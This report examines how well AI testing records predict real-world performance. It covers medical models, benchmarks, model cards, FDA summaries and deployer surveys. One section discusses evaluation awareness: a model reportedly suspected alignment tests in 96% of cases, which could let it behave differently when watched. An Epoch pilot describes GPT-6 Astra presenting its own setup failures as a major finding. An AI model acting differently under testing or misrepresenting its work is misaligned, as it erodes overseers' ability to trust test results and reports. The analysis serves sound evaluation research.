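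Bean and colleagues also checked whether two tests without human participants could have predicted the problem. They first scored the models on 236 questions from MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, chosen to match the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while people using it for the matching scenario scored below 20%, and the two sets of scores were largely unrelated. They then had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, more often than real people, and did poorly on different scenarios than real people did. A success rate with "simulated users" in a testing record therefore deserves nearly as much caution as an exam score.

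The participants were acting out a scenario and weren't ill or frightened, and the experiment took place in 2024 with models that are now old. Newer models may ask better questions or give clearer advice, which would narrow the gap. Bean and colleagues think it equally possible that newer models will score higher alone without helping people more. Only another experiment with real users can show which is true, and a health service that plans to offer patients a chatbot could run a small one.

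### Different tasks: benchmarks and real work

A company choosing between general-purpose models often looks at an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes one of the best known. A single index hides differences between benchmarks that matter to a buyer. When OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came out, it led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but Lee showed in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it trailed by 164 to 167 on programming. A software company that relied on the overall score would have picked the weaker model for its purposes.

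Epoch also tested models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch graded the models' work by the standards it applies to employees. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the October round covered six models and 11 tasks. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the requirements. In that round, the index was a decent guide to which models would do equally well.

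In November the index was a poor guide to performance on Epoch's tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied on the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the employee standard. The tasks were few and all came from one organisation, so the 17-point gap may not carry over to a law firm or a hospital. Still, the result shows that two models with similar index scores can differ a lot on the work a particular deployer needs done.

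Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it, so a model that meets 65% of the requirements hasn't finished 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't produce an answer, then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was studying. Someone has to notice a mistake like that before the rest of the work is useful. Hong and colleagues dropped a simpler task, basic chart-making, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

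Programming benchmarks have a similar weakness, because automated tests decide whether the code is correct. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked maintainers of open-source software to review AI-written fixes that had passed the tests of a popular benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected roughly half. Code can pass every test and still be hard to maintain or cause problems that the tests don't cover. The comparison is a little harsh on the AI, which couldn't revise its work after comments as a human programmer would. The fixes also came from systems of 2024 and 2025, so the share rejected may well be lower now. Besides the pass rate, a deployer still needs to know how often its own engineers would accept the code.

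### Different behaviour: models that suspect a test

Unlike a sepsis model, the most capable language models can often detect that they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It matters most for safety tests such as alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has a chance to do something harmful or dishonest. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

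Suppose that a model does nothing unsafe in 1,000 test scenarios. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence that it would act unsafely in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations (the upper end of a 95% interval). Now suppose it suspected a test in 960 of the 1,000 scenarios. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and no unsafe behavior in 40 scenarios is consistent with a true rate as high as 7%. If the model rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the 7% figure is the relevant one, and it is more than 20 times the first.

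The model may still be safe, and the good result may still be true. A restaurant that knew about a hygiene inspection may be just as clean on other days, but passing gives the inspector less evidence of that than passing a surprise visit would have. A model may also consider that a scenario might be a test without believing it, and then act exactly as it would have otherwise.

How much a deployer should discount the result depends on whether suspicion changes what the model does and how often the model has the same suspicion during real tasks. The 96% figure doesn't measure either. Testers can check the first by comparing the scenarios in which the model suspected a test with those in which it didn't, or by making the scenarios more realistic and seeing whether behaviour gets worse, though a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. If the model also suspects a test during most real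 tasks, then test and use are more alike than they seem, and the deployer can give the result more weight.

Tests built from real users' recorded requests should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested than invented scenarios do. They could also let a developer forecast how often a problem will appear after release and then check the forecast, much as Wong, Currey and colleagues checked Epic's AUROC. Deployers do not yet have a figure for the effect of evaluation awareness to compare with the other figures.

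### How much to allow for

The sizes below come from particular systems and shouldn't be added together or applied as standard corrections.

| Cause | Size of gap | Could the deployer have seen it in the record? |
|---|---|---|
| Different patients and a different definition of sepsis (Epic's first sepsis model) | AUROC of 0.63 at Michigan, against 0.76–0.83 from Epic | Not the size. A clear definition of sepsis would have been a warning |
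| Different hospital, accurate average (Epic's ward deterioration model) | 0.63 to 0.85 by site, against 0.80 from Epic | Partly, from the differences between Epic's three test sites |
| Fine-tuned model at a new hospital (Epic's second sepsis model) | AUROC close to Epic's figure or better, but 21 to 35 alerts per case within 12 hours | The AUROC, yes. The number of alerts can't be worked out from it |
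| Passing time | Gradual decline, most noticeable at one year | No, it takes repeated local tests |
| Different users (medical chatbots) | About 60 points for naming conditions, at least 12 for choosing what to do | No, neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted it |
| Different tasks (Epoch's own work) | 17 points between two models that roughly tie on the index | Not from the index. Scores by subject might have given a hint |
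| Human reviewers instead of automated tests (AI-written code) | Roughly half of the passing fixes turned down | No, a pass rate covers only what the tests check |
| Suspicion of being tested (Claude Mythos 5.2) | Unknown; suspicion in 96% of cases | How often it happens, if the tester reports it. Its effect in use, no |

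## Audits of what testing records contain and omit

Auditors who checked thousands of testing records for language models, benchmarks and medical devices found that many lack facts a buyer would need to decide how far to rely on a system. Some of the best-known figures, though, make the records look worse than they are.

### Published scores for language models

The largest of these audits dates from June 2026. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, pooled 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. The results came from 30 organisations, through public leaderboards, the output of common testing software and direct contributions. After matching up different names for the same model or benchmark, the researchers had 50,461 separate entries, each a combination of a model, a benchmark and a metric. They then measured four things:

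| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Entries with at least one setting missing that is needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Completeness | Share of 28 descriptive fields filled in for a benchmark | 10.7% (median) |
| Provenance | Model-benchmark pairs with results from one party only | 98.2% |
| Comparability | Groups in which several organisations reported the same metric and their scores differed by more than 5% of its scale | 51.9% |

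For most benchmarks, the reproducibility check covers only the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, and the maximum length of the model's answers. For tests of agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the check also covers the surrounding software, the test plan and the limits on the test. No agent entry gave the plan or the limits.

A buyer needs this information because the set-up can change a score a great deal, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on the games benchmark. However, a missing setting doesn't make the score wrong, and the original report may state a setting that the database omits. An entry can also pass the check and still be hard to repeat, because the check doesn't cover details such as the hardware.

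The median completeness of 10.7% is three fields out of 28. This is weak evidence that benchmarks are badly documented, because most of the fields come from "benchmark cards" that another tool generates from papers and web pages, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks have one. Among the benchmarks with results for GPT-5, an older OpenAI model, those with a card were 93% complete and those without were 11% complete. Two fields are empty for every benchmark in the database, so the highest possible score is 93%, or 26 of 28. The median benchmark scores badly because it has no card, and would even if its makers had published a thorough paper. Completeness also doesn't measure quality. Reuel and colleagues warn that developers may present a high score as evidence of a good test when it only shows that someone filled in the fields.

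The single party behind a score is often independent of the developer, so the provenance figure does not mean that buyers usually have only the developer's word. Results from the developer alone made up 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety ones. Many of the 5,816 models are probably too obscure for anyone to test twice. Well-known models get more attention. For example, 19 organisations had reported results for GPT-5. On MMLU-Pro, a popular test of knowledge and reasoning, 41.4% of models had results from at least two organisations.

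The comparability figure is based on just 181 groups, of which 94 exceeded the threshold. Among all the model-benchmark pairs with results from several parties (about 900), only 7.2% exceeded it, presumably because most of those parties hadn't reported the same metric. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, so a difference of six answers on a 100-question benchmark exceeds it.

Some of the differences are too large to be due to chance. Three organisations reported scores for GPT-5 on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and they ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. A deployer that needs 90% accuracy could accept or reject the model depending on which score it used. Llama 3.2 had an even larger gap on MMLU-Pro, from 20.9% to 61.8%, but it is a family of models of different sizes, and the two organisations may not have tested the same one. In samples the researchers checked, their name-matching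 was correct for 98.3% of models but only 77.4% of benchmarks, so some of the other gaps may also come from comparing different models or benchmarks.

The audit covers only published results for language models, mainly leading models and English-language benchmarks. It excludes private records, such as a validation study that a vendor sends to a hospital. Its findings therefore apply best to a company that chooses a general-purpose model from public scores. Such a company usually can't tell how the tester obtained those scores.

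### Whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests

A buyer who sees a score for "reasoning" or "safety" also needs to know whether the benchmark measures that quality, a property researchers call construct validity. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Of these papers, 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most papers (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".

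A reader who knows the number of questions can often work out a missing uncertainty estimate, but making up for a test of the wrong thing is much harder. The review cites benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners chose numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a high score wouldn't show that a model can handle the awkward figures in a company's accounts.

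The review's percentages are approximate because reviewers often had to use judgement to answer its questions. A second expert reviewed 46 of the papers, and average agreement between reviewers was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Another way to check construct validity is to see whether benchmarks with the same label rank models in the same order. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked the models differently. By contrast, rankings on capability benchmarks often agreed as closely between different labels, such as reasoning and knowledge, as within one label. A high "reasoning" score may therefore reflect general ability more than reasoning in particular.

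Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias, were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model, so a buyer may take a good score as evidence of fairness when it mostly reflects good reasoning. Desai and colleagues caution that weak agreement between benchmarks doesn't prove any of them invalid, since researchers may reasonably mean different things by "bias". But a buyer can't tell from a benchmark's label which meaning it uses.

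### Model cards and the download experiment

Model cards should supply some of the context that a score lacks, but early ones often didn't. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share them, as of October 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, and these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The cards described how developers had trained the models far more often than how well the models worked:

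| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |

The evaluation sections that did exist tended to give results for the whole test set, which can hide errors in particular groups. The share of cards with a limitations or evaluation section was also falling over time. The researchers searched for sections by keyword, so they may have missed limitations mentioned elsewhere in a card. The figures are a poor guide to what commercial vendors provide today, because they are four years old and anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face, including students and hobbyists.

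The same researchers tested whether better cards affect how much people use a model. One of them, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had no card or a very short one. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the new cards, and used 92 similar models without new cards as a control group. In one batch of 16 models, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% interval 10.6% to 47.5%), with no significant change in the control group. Downloads for the other 26 models, which formed a second batch, rose by 2.2%, about the same as in the control group.

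Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This explanation isn't very convincing, because they uploaded the two batches only a week apart and Thanksgiving fell within three weeks of both. The control group also went through the holiday. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that detailed cards increase downloads.

Even a clear increase in downloads wouldn't show that people were relying on the models more appropriately. Suppose 100 people a week download a model, and it suits 60 of them. If a new card attracts 29 more people whom the model doesn't suit, downloads rise by 29% but the share of suitable users falls from 60% to 47%. If the card instead deters 30 of the 40 unsuitable users, downloads fall by 30% and the share of suitable users rises to 86%. An honest limitations section should sometimes reduce downloads. To learn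 whether a card helped, researchers would have to find out what people used the model for and whether they avoided the uses the card advised against.

### Public evidence for medical devices

Hospitals might hope for better records, because medical devices often need a regulator's permission. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a summary of the evidence behind its decisions. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, read the summaries for 691 AI devices that it had cleared by July 2023. Many of the facts they looked for are ones a hospital needs to work out how far to rely on a device:

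| Fact | Summaries that give it |
|---|---|
| Sample size | 46.7% |
| Sensitivity | 24.0% |
| Specificity | 22.0% |
| Study sites | 18.4% |
| An assessment of bias, such as results by sex or age | 8.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 6.2% |
| Demographics of the people studied | 4.5% |

The low share of summaries that report positive predictive value matters least, since a hospital can calculate it from sensitivity, specificity and its own base rate, as long as the summary gives the first two. However, the FDA's list includes scanners, which don't flag patients and so may have no sensitivity to report. Among devices that do flag patients, the share of summaries that give sensitivity is probably higher than 24.0%.

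Among summaries that gave the sample size, the median was 300. If 90 of 300 people had the condition and the device flagged 81 of them, its sensitivity would be 90%, with a 95% interval from about 82% to 95%. A hospital could use that estimate, but it should plan for the possibility that the device misses nearly one case in five.

Reporting has become better in some ways and worse in others. Manufacturers assessed bias for 19.3% of the devices cleared since 2021, up from 2.5% before. But the share of summaries with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%.

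In a newer audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence that such devices help patients. They covered all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025, and linked 34 of them to registered trials. Twelve had posted results, 12 had led to a peer-reviewed paper, and only three had evaluated patient outcomes such as death or serious illness. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy or something similar. Manufacturers can usually avoid patient-outcome trials because the FDA's most common route to market, 510(k), requires them only to show that a device is substantially equivalent to an existing one.

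The auditors found three, but the true number may be higher. They took trial numbers from the FDA's pages, which might not list a trial that began after clearance, and they didn't systematically search for unregistered studies. The count of 12 papers also understates what a hospital could find in journals, because it includes only papers from the registered trials. Lin and colleagues looked for any peer-reviewed research on a device's performance and found some for 39.4% of their 691 devices.

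A trial that measures deaths can show whether a device is worth buying, but a nurse deciding whether to act on a flag needs to know how often flags like it are right. For staff who rely on the device day to day, the shortage of sensitivity and specificity figures is therefore a more serious problem than any shortage of outcome trials.

Records elsewhere have similar gaps. *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, a Japanese review, found that none of 20 approved products came with complete information on the sex, age and ethnicity or nationality of the patients in tests of the software alone. One of the records does usefully break down a lung-nodule tool's results by make of scanner. Sensitivity was similar, at 69% on Siemens machines and 67% on Philips ones, but there were 2.9 false alarms per patient on Siemens and 1.5 on Philips. Hospitals can directly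 use the figures for the scanner they own.

Disclosure also seems to vary by type of product. In veterinary medicine, *A systematic audit of transparency and validation disclosure* found that 36.8% of vendors publish specific accuracy figures for imaging tools, but only 2.1% do for generative and "ambient" tools, such as software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes. There may be no agreed way to score notes, but buyers of these tools have almost no published accuracy figures to judge them by.

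### What outside evaluators need to disclose

Tests by outsiders should be more convincing than a developer's own, but readers often can't tell how thorough those tests were. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), system cards often mention outside evaluators only in general terms, with little detail about their methods. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says that these evaluators often have limited model access, information and time.

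A system card might describe a strong test and a weak one in the same words, even though they justify different levels of trust. Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has some serious flaw, and then reads that an outside firm found no sign of it. If the firm's test would have caught the flaw 90% of the time, the probability falls to about 4%. If the firm had two days and a restricted version of the model, and would have caught the flaw only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 26%.

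In September 2026 several leading AI companies called for embedding outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with much greater access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to make the results useful. Disclosure is a large part of the answer. In an open letter with more than 100 signatories, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), researchers and evaluators call for openness about:

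- the methods and findings
- the kind of access the evaluators had
- the terms of the evaluation
- any conflicts of interest

The letter also asks that evaluators keep full editorial control, that no payment depend on what they find, and that they be free to report disagreements with each other and with company staff. A hospital could ask whether a third-party test of its own tool met these conditions.

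Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the usual practice of giving outsiders only the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo, which carries out such tests and so has an interest in greater access, argues that this practice misses risks that arise while a company uses the model internally. This objection is less serious for deployers, because they will use the final version. The short testing time is probably a bigger concern for them.

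OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, 2026, but it is still unclear how much these will improve the records. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

### Developers' reasons for leaving things out

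Security is one of four main reasons developers can give for omitting information, and it is a good reason to withhold certain details. If a developer publishes its test questions, they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then score well from memory. A full account of how a model answered questions about weapons might also help someone build one. But neither risk applies to disclosing the number of questions, the temperature setting or the sensitivity of a sepsis alert.

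Competition is a plausible reason for keeping training methods secret, but it explains less about the omissions that auditors have counted. Developers on Hugging Face described training, which might help a rival, about four times as often as limitations. They were already sharing their models, so commercial vendors may behave differently. The June 2026 audit provides better evidence because it included 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both the developer and an outsider had reported results. The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outsiders' entries contained only 16.6% of them on average. Outsiders have no product to protect, so much of the omission is probably habit. Vendors do have a commercial reason to hide bad results, though buyers have an equally good reason to want them disclosed.

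Some gaps in testing records are much easier to fill than others. The detailed cards in the download experiment took about 40 minutes each to write, which is trivial next to the work of building a model, though that doesn't include running new tests. Trials at several hospitals are far more expensive, and Abulibdeh and colleagues point out that the software may be out of date by the time a trial ends. They also argue that manufacturers have little incentive to pay for trials when investors reward FDA clearance and insurers cover cleared devices without evidence of better outcomes. This plausibly explains why trials are missing, but not why a manufacturer that has already run a study would leave out the sample size.

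Length is the weakest of the four reasons, because the sample size, sensitivity and specificity fit on one line and the average Hugging Face card was only 191 words long. A 319-page system card is already too long for most buyers, though, and adding to it could make the information they need harder to find.

A buyer can also ask for missing figures privately. A confidentiality agreement would address most worries about competition and many about security, and sending figures from a finished study takes almost no effort. A vendor that advertises an accuracy percentage must have counted the test cases to calculate it, so it has little excuse for withholding the number of cases from a buyer.

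## Surveys and interviews on how deployers use testing records

A testing record can change how far a deployer relies on a system only if the deployer has the record, someone reads it, and what they read affects a decision. Surveys of deployers tend not to separate these three steps, and most instead measure whether the deployer ran its own tests. Audits give a fair picture of which facts published records contain. Interviews offer a little evidence on whether anyone reads them, and the evidence on decisions is mostly indirect.

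### How many hospitals test their own models

The best data come from the United States, where the American Hospital Association surveys hospitals every year about their information technology. The person who knows most about the subject, usually the chief information officer, answers for each hospital. Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers from 2,425 hospitals. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools* (McDill, 2025), the university's summary of the work, reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of the hospitals that used them, 61% had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias.

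*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a federal analysis of the next year's survey, seems to show much more testing. It reports that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024. Of those, 82% had evaluated it for accuracy and 74% for bias.

It would be a mistake to conclude that accuracy testing rose from 61% to 82% in a year. Hospitals could answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none of their models. The 82% includes every hospital that had tested at least a few, while Nong's 61% almost certainly includes only those that had tested most or all. Chang and colleagues give both counts for both years:

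| Share of hospitals using predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested most or all models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested at least a few models for bias | 73% | 74% |
| Tested most or all models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Monitored at least a few models after introducing them | not asked | 79% |

So the share of hospitals doing any testing hardly changed, but more hospitals were testing most of their models. The same correction applies to Bielick and colleagues' figure that about two in five hospitals don't evaluate their models locally, which probably includes many hospitals that test some of their models.

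The questions about accuracy and bias were the same in both years, so a change of wording can't explain the rise. A change in who answered might explain some of it, because the response rate fell from 58% to 51%. Chang and colleagues also report that the share of hospitals using predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%, but this increase is less certain because that question changed. In 2023 hospitals picked the kinds of model they used from a list, and in 2024 they answered yes or no for each kind, which tends to produce more yes answers.

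The result also depends on which hospitals the researchers include. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) used the same 2024 survey but added hospitals whose models run outside their patient-record software. In this larger group, 65.6% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, and 46.7% had tested most or all for both accuracy and bias and also monitored them in use.

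In 2024, 15% of hospitals answered "don't know" about accuracy, which seems to leave only about 3% that had tested none of their models. Some respondents may not have known because a committee or a department head did the testing, as IT staff shared responsibility for evaluating models at only 41% of hospitals. If the chief information officer doesn't know whether anyone has tested a model, the nurses who use it probably don't know either.

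These figures rest on a loose definition of local evaluation. A check on 40 patients counts as much as a study of 40,000. The question also asked about data "from your hospital or health system", so a small rural hospital could truthfully answer yes if its parent company had tested the model at a large city hospital. That result might not hold at the rural hospital, since the first Epic sepsis model's AUROC varied widely between hospitals.

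The survey's questions on predictive AI don't cover vendors' records. A hospital that studied the vendor's validation report closely but ran no test of its own would count as not having evaluated the model. A hospital would also count as having evaluated all its models if it tested them and ignored the results.

### Which hospitals test least

Independent hospitals test least, as Chang and colleagues' 2024 figures show:

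| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested most or all for accuracy | Tested most or all for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 31% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% |
| Rural | 60% | 50% |
| Urban | 75% | 61% |
| Using the leading vendor's record software | 80% | 64% |
| Using other record software | 52% | 45% |

Independent hospitals are more likely to be small and rural, so the table can't separate the effects of independence, size and location. Size seems to matter less than independence. Among hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 65% had tested most or all of their models for accuracy, compared with 74% of the largest. The gap between independent hospitals and those in systems is also growing. Accuracy testing rose from 66% to 76% at hospitals in systems, but went from 44% to 41% at independent ones, a drop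 small enough to be due to chance.

However, only 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI at all, compared with 86% of hospitals in systems. By a rough calculation from these figures, about two-thirds of the hospitals that don't test most of their models belong to a system. A programme that helped only independent hospitals would therefore miss most of them.

Nong and colleagues found that hospitals with higher profit margins and those that build their own models were more likely to test their predictive AI models. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports their explanation that building and evaluating a model take similar skills. Hospitals that used models to predict inpatients' risks tested more than those that used them for billing or outpatient follow-up. The researchers suspect that hospitals wrongly see administrative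 uses as less risky.

The researchers suggest that hospitals skip testing because of cost, a lack of technical staff or financial incentives, underestimation of the harm, and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The hospitals did not give these reasons themselves. Some small hospitals may also have a better reason, since they see too few cases to learn much from their own tests.

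### Whether clinicians read the record

*Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) explains that American vendors of certified record software have had to make validation results for their predictive tools available to users since January 2025. The requirement doesn't guarantee that anyone opens them.

Interviews with European hospital staff suggest that some don't use testing records. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 55 people in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland, including clinicians, managers, IT staff and developers, for a project called CAIDX. One radiologist said that the tools in daily use are all certified and that questioning their validity is a job for other people. The radiologist had no time to check them and said, "I assume that every icon that lands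 on my desktop has been checked", but also warned against relying on AI too much.

It is reasonable for doctors to assume that someone else has validated a device, because a hospital couldn't function if every doctor personally validated every one. But the assumption is only safe if someone has done the checking. Goerss and colleagues say that many physicians assume the hospital or the manufacturer has dealt with it, and call the result a dangerous gap in responsibility. In the American survey, 74% of hospitals had more than one person or group accountable for evaluating predictive AI, and about a quarter had four. Having several groups could make the checking thorough, but it could also create such a gap if each group leaves the work to the others.

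The interviews are better evidence that this attitude exists than of how common it is. The two clearest statements of it come from the same radiologist. The researchers formally analysed only the 16 interviews and group discussions held in Rostock, Germany, then asked colleagues at the other sites to compare the findings with their own notes. They recruited people by word of mouth and acknowledge that AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented. Enthusiasts might be less inclined than others to check a tool, or more interested in how it works.

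Clinicians did want some information. From the interviews, Goerss and colleagues compiled a list of questions that users would put to a vendor:

- what the tool is for, and what it adds to the best existing method
- how good it is, including its sensitivity and specificity
- what data the vendor trained it on and how the vendor validated it
- which features led to a particular output
- what its limits are and how people might misuse it

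A good model card would cover nearly all of these. Goerss and colleagues also write that clinicians lack relevant information from manufacturers, but they cite earlier research for this, not their own interviews. The list shows what users want to know, but not whether they had asked a vendor and received no answer, or whether they would read an answer if they got one. One urologist wanted a "More Information" button for cases where the result seems doubtful, which suggests that some clinicians would consult a record when a case puzzles them but not study it beforehand.

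Clinicians who don't yet have AI tools seem keener to see performance figures. Rainey, McFadden and Gill (2026), in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer*, interviewed six clinicians and seven members of the public in Northern Ireland, where the health service doesn't yet use AI to diagnose lung cancer. Both groups wanted a tool's performance to be clear and easy to find. A radiographer expected staff to know the tool's sensitivity and specificity for detecting nodules, and the report on each scan to include these figures. A nurse wanted to know the evidence behind a tool before fully committing to its answer for a patient.

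These clinicians could easily say they would want the evidence, because none of them had to find time to read it during a shift. All 13 people had also volunteered after answering an earlier survey on the subject, so they were probably more interested than most. The contrast with the radiologist in the CAIDX interviews may mean that interest fades once a tool becomes routine, but comparing two small groups from different health systems can't establish that.

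The Northern Irish interviews also show what people assume about testing when they haven't seen a record. One member of the public imagined that medical AI is tested much like a new drug. In the United States, at least, this is usually wrong, because very few AI devices have been through trials that measure patient outcomes. Another participant suggested that people need to hear that an AI has read 10,000 scans without an error, or has a success rate of 99.999%. Someone who expects figures like these might reject a useful tool because of an accurately reported sensitivity of 90%.

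### What companies let a test result decide

Surveys of companies more often concern AI agents, and the tests are again mostly the company's own. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 140 people by VentureBeat, a technology news site. It asked whether their organisations let agents change live software based on automated test results alone, without human approval. Of the about 118 respondents whose organisations use autonomous agents, 32% said their organisation already allowed this for certain low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% said it was building towards it within a year. The combined share fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%.

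With 118 respondents, the August figure has a 95% interval of about 47% to 65%. If July's sample was about the same size, the 19-point drop has an interval of about 7 to 31 points, so random sampling error alone is unlikely to explain it. But neither sample was random. A separate group of readers and panel members chose to take part each month, and differences between the groups could produce a drop even if no company had changed its policy.

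More of the August respondents made the final decision on AI purchases (53%, up from 44% in July), but this can't explain the drop. In July these decision-makers were more willing than respondents overall to do without human approval (88% against 75%), so having more of them in August should have raised the total. Their own figure also fell, to 61%. Differences in industry or company size might still matter. The share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month, which is implausibly fast for companies adopting software and makes it doubtful that the two groups are comparable. But the share expecting human review to grow more than any other area of reliability spending barely changed, from 31% to 30%.

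The swing therefore shows that August's respondents were more cautious than July's, but it is only weak evidence that companies in general became more cautious. Surveying the same companies each month would give much stronger evidence.

VentureBeat still asked a good question, because the answers show what companies let test results decide. If a company releases every change that passes its tests, the results determine its release decisions by design. Few of the other surveys come as close to measuring reliance on test results. However, the question covers only companies' tests of their own agents, and a company might treat a vendor's model card quite differently.

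Companies have some reason to keep human approval. Among respondents whose organisations test before release, 61% reported at least one case in the past year in which an agent or language-model feature passed internal tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. This doesn't show that the tests are bad, because a company that released 200 features and saw one fail would give the same answer as a company that released two and saw both fail. To decide whether to drop human approval, a company needs to know what share of passing changes later fail and how serious those failures are.

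Other companies seem to deal with weak tests by giving agents less to do. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* (2025) summarises research led by Melissa Pan, who surveyed more than 300 teams with agents in live use. Reliability was their main difficulty, partly because it is hard to check whether an agent's work is correct. Most teams used simple methods and off-the-shelf models, and 68% of the agents ran for fewer than ten steps before needing human input. This is sensible, because a company can limit the harm from each mistake even when it can't estimate how often an agent is wrong.

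General surveys of trust are less useful here. Fortune (2025) reports on a survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services, sponsored by Workato and Amazon Web Services, which both sell technology services. In July 2025, 43% said they trusted agents only with limited or routine tasks, but this answer may reflect a testing record, a bad experience or something the respondent read in the news.

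### Whether a result changes the choice of system

Evidence suggests that practical considerations, as well as test results, strongly influence which systems organisations choose. Hospitals tend to buy AI from the company that supplies their record software. In 2024, 80% of hospitals with predictive AI used models from that supplier. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that, in the 2025 survey, hospitals with Epic's software were about 20 percentage points more likely than others to use AI, after allowing for differences such as size and finances. Everson and colleagues suggest that a hospital's supplier and resources may drive adoption more than its ability to evaluate AI.

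Hospitals may still be choosing well, since a model already connected to the patient records may be a better buy than a slightly more accurate one that takes months to install. In the CAIDX interviews, a radiologist described giving up on appealing applications because of their price, and people from both hospitals and industry complained about poor technical interfaces. Some hospitals also pursued AI partly to signal that they are modern, which is a worse reason to ignore a test result than price or ease of integration.

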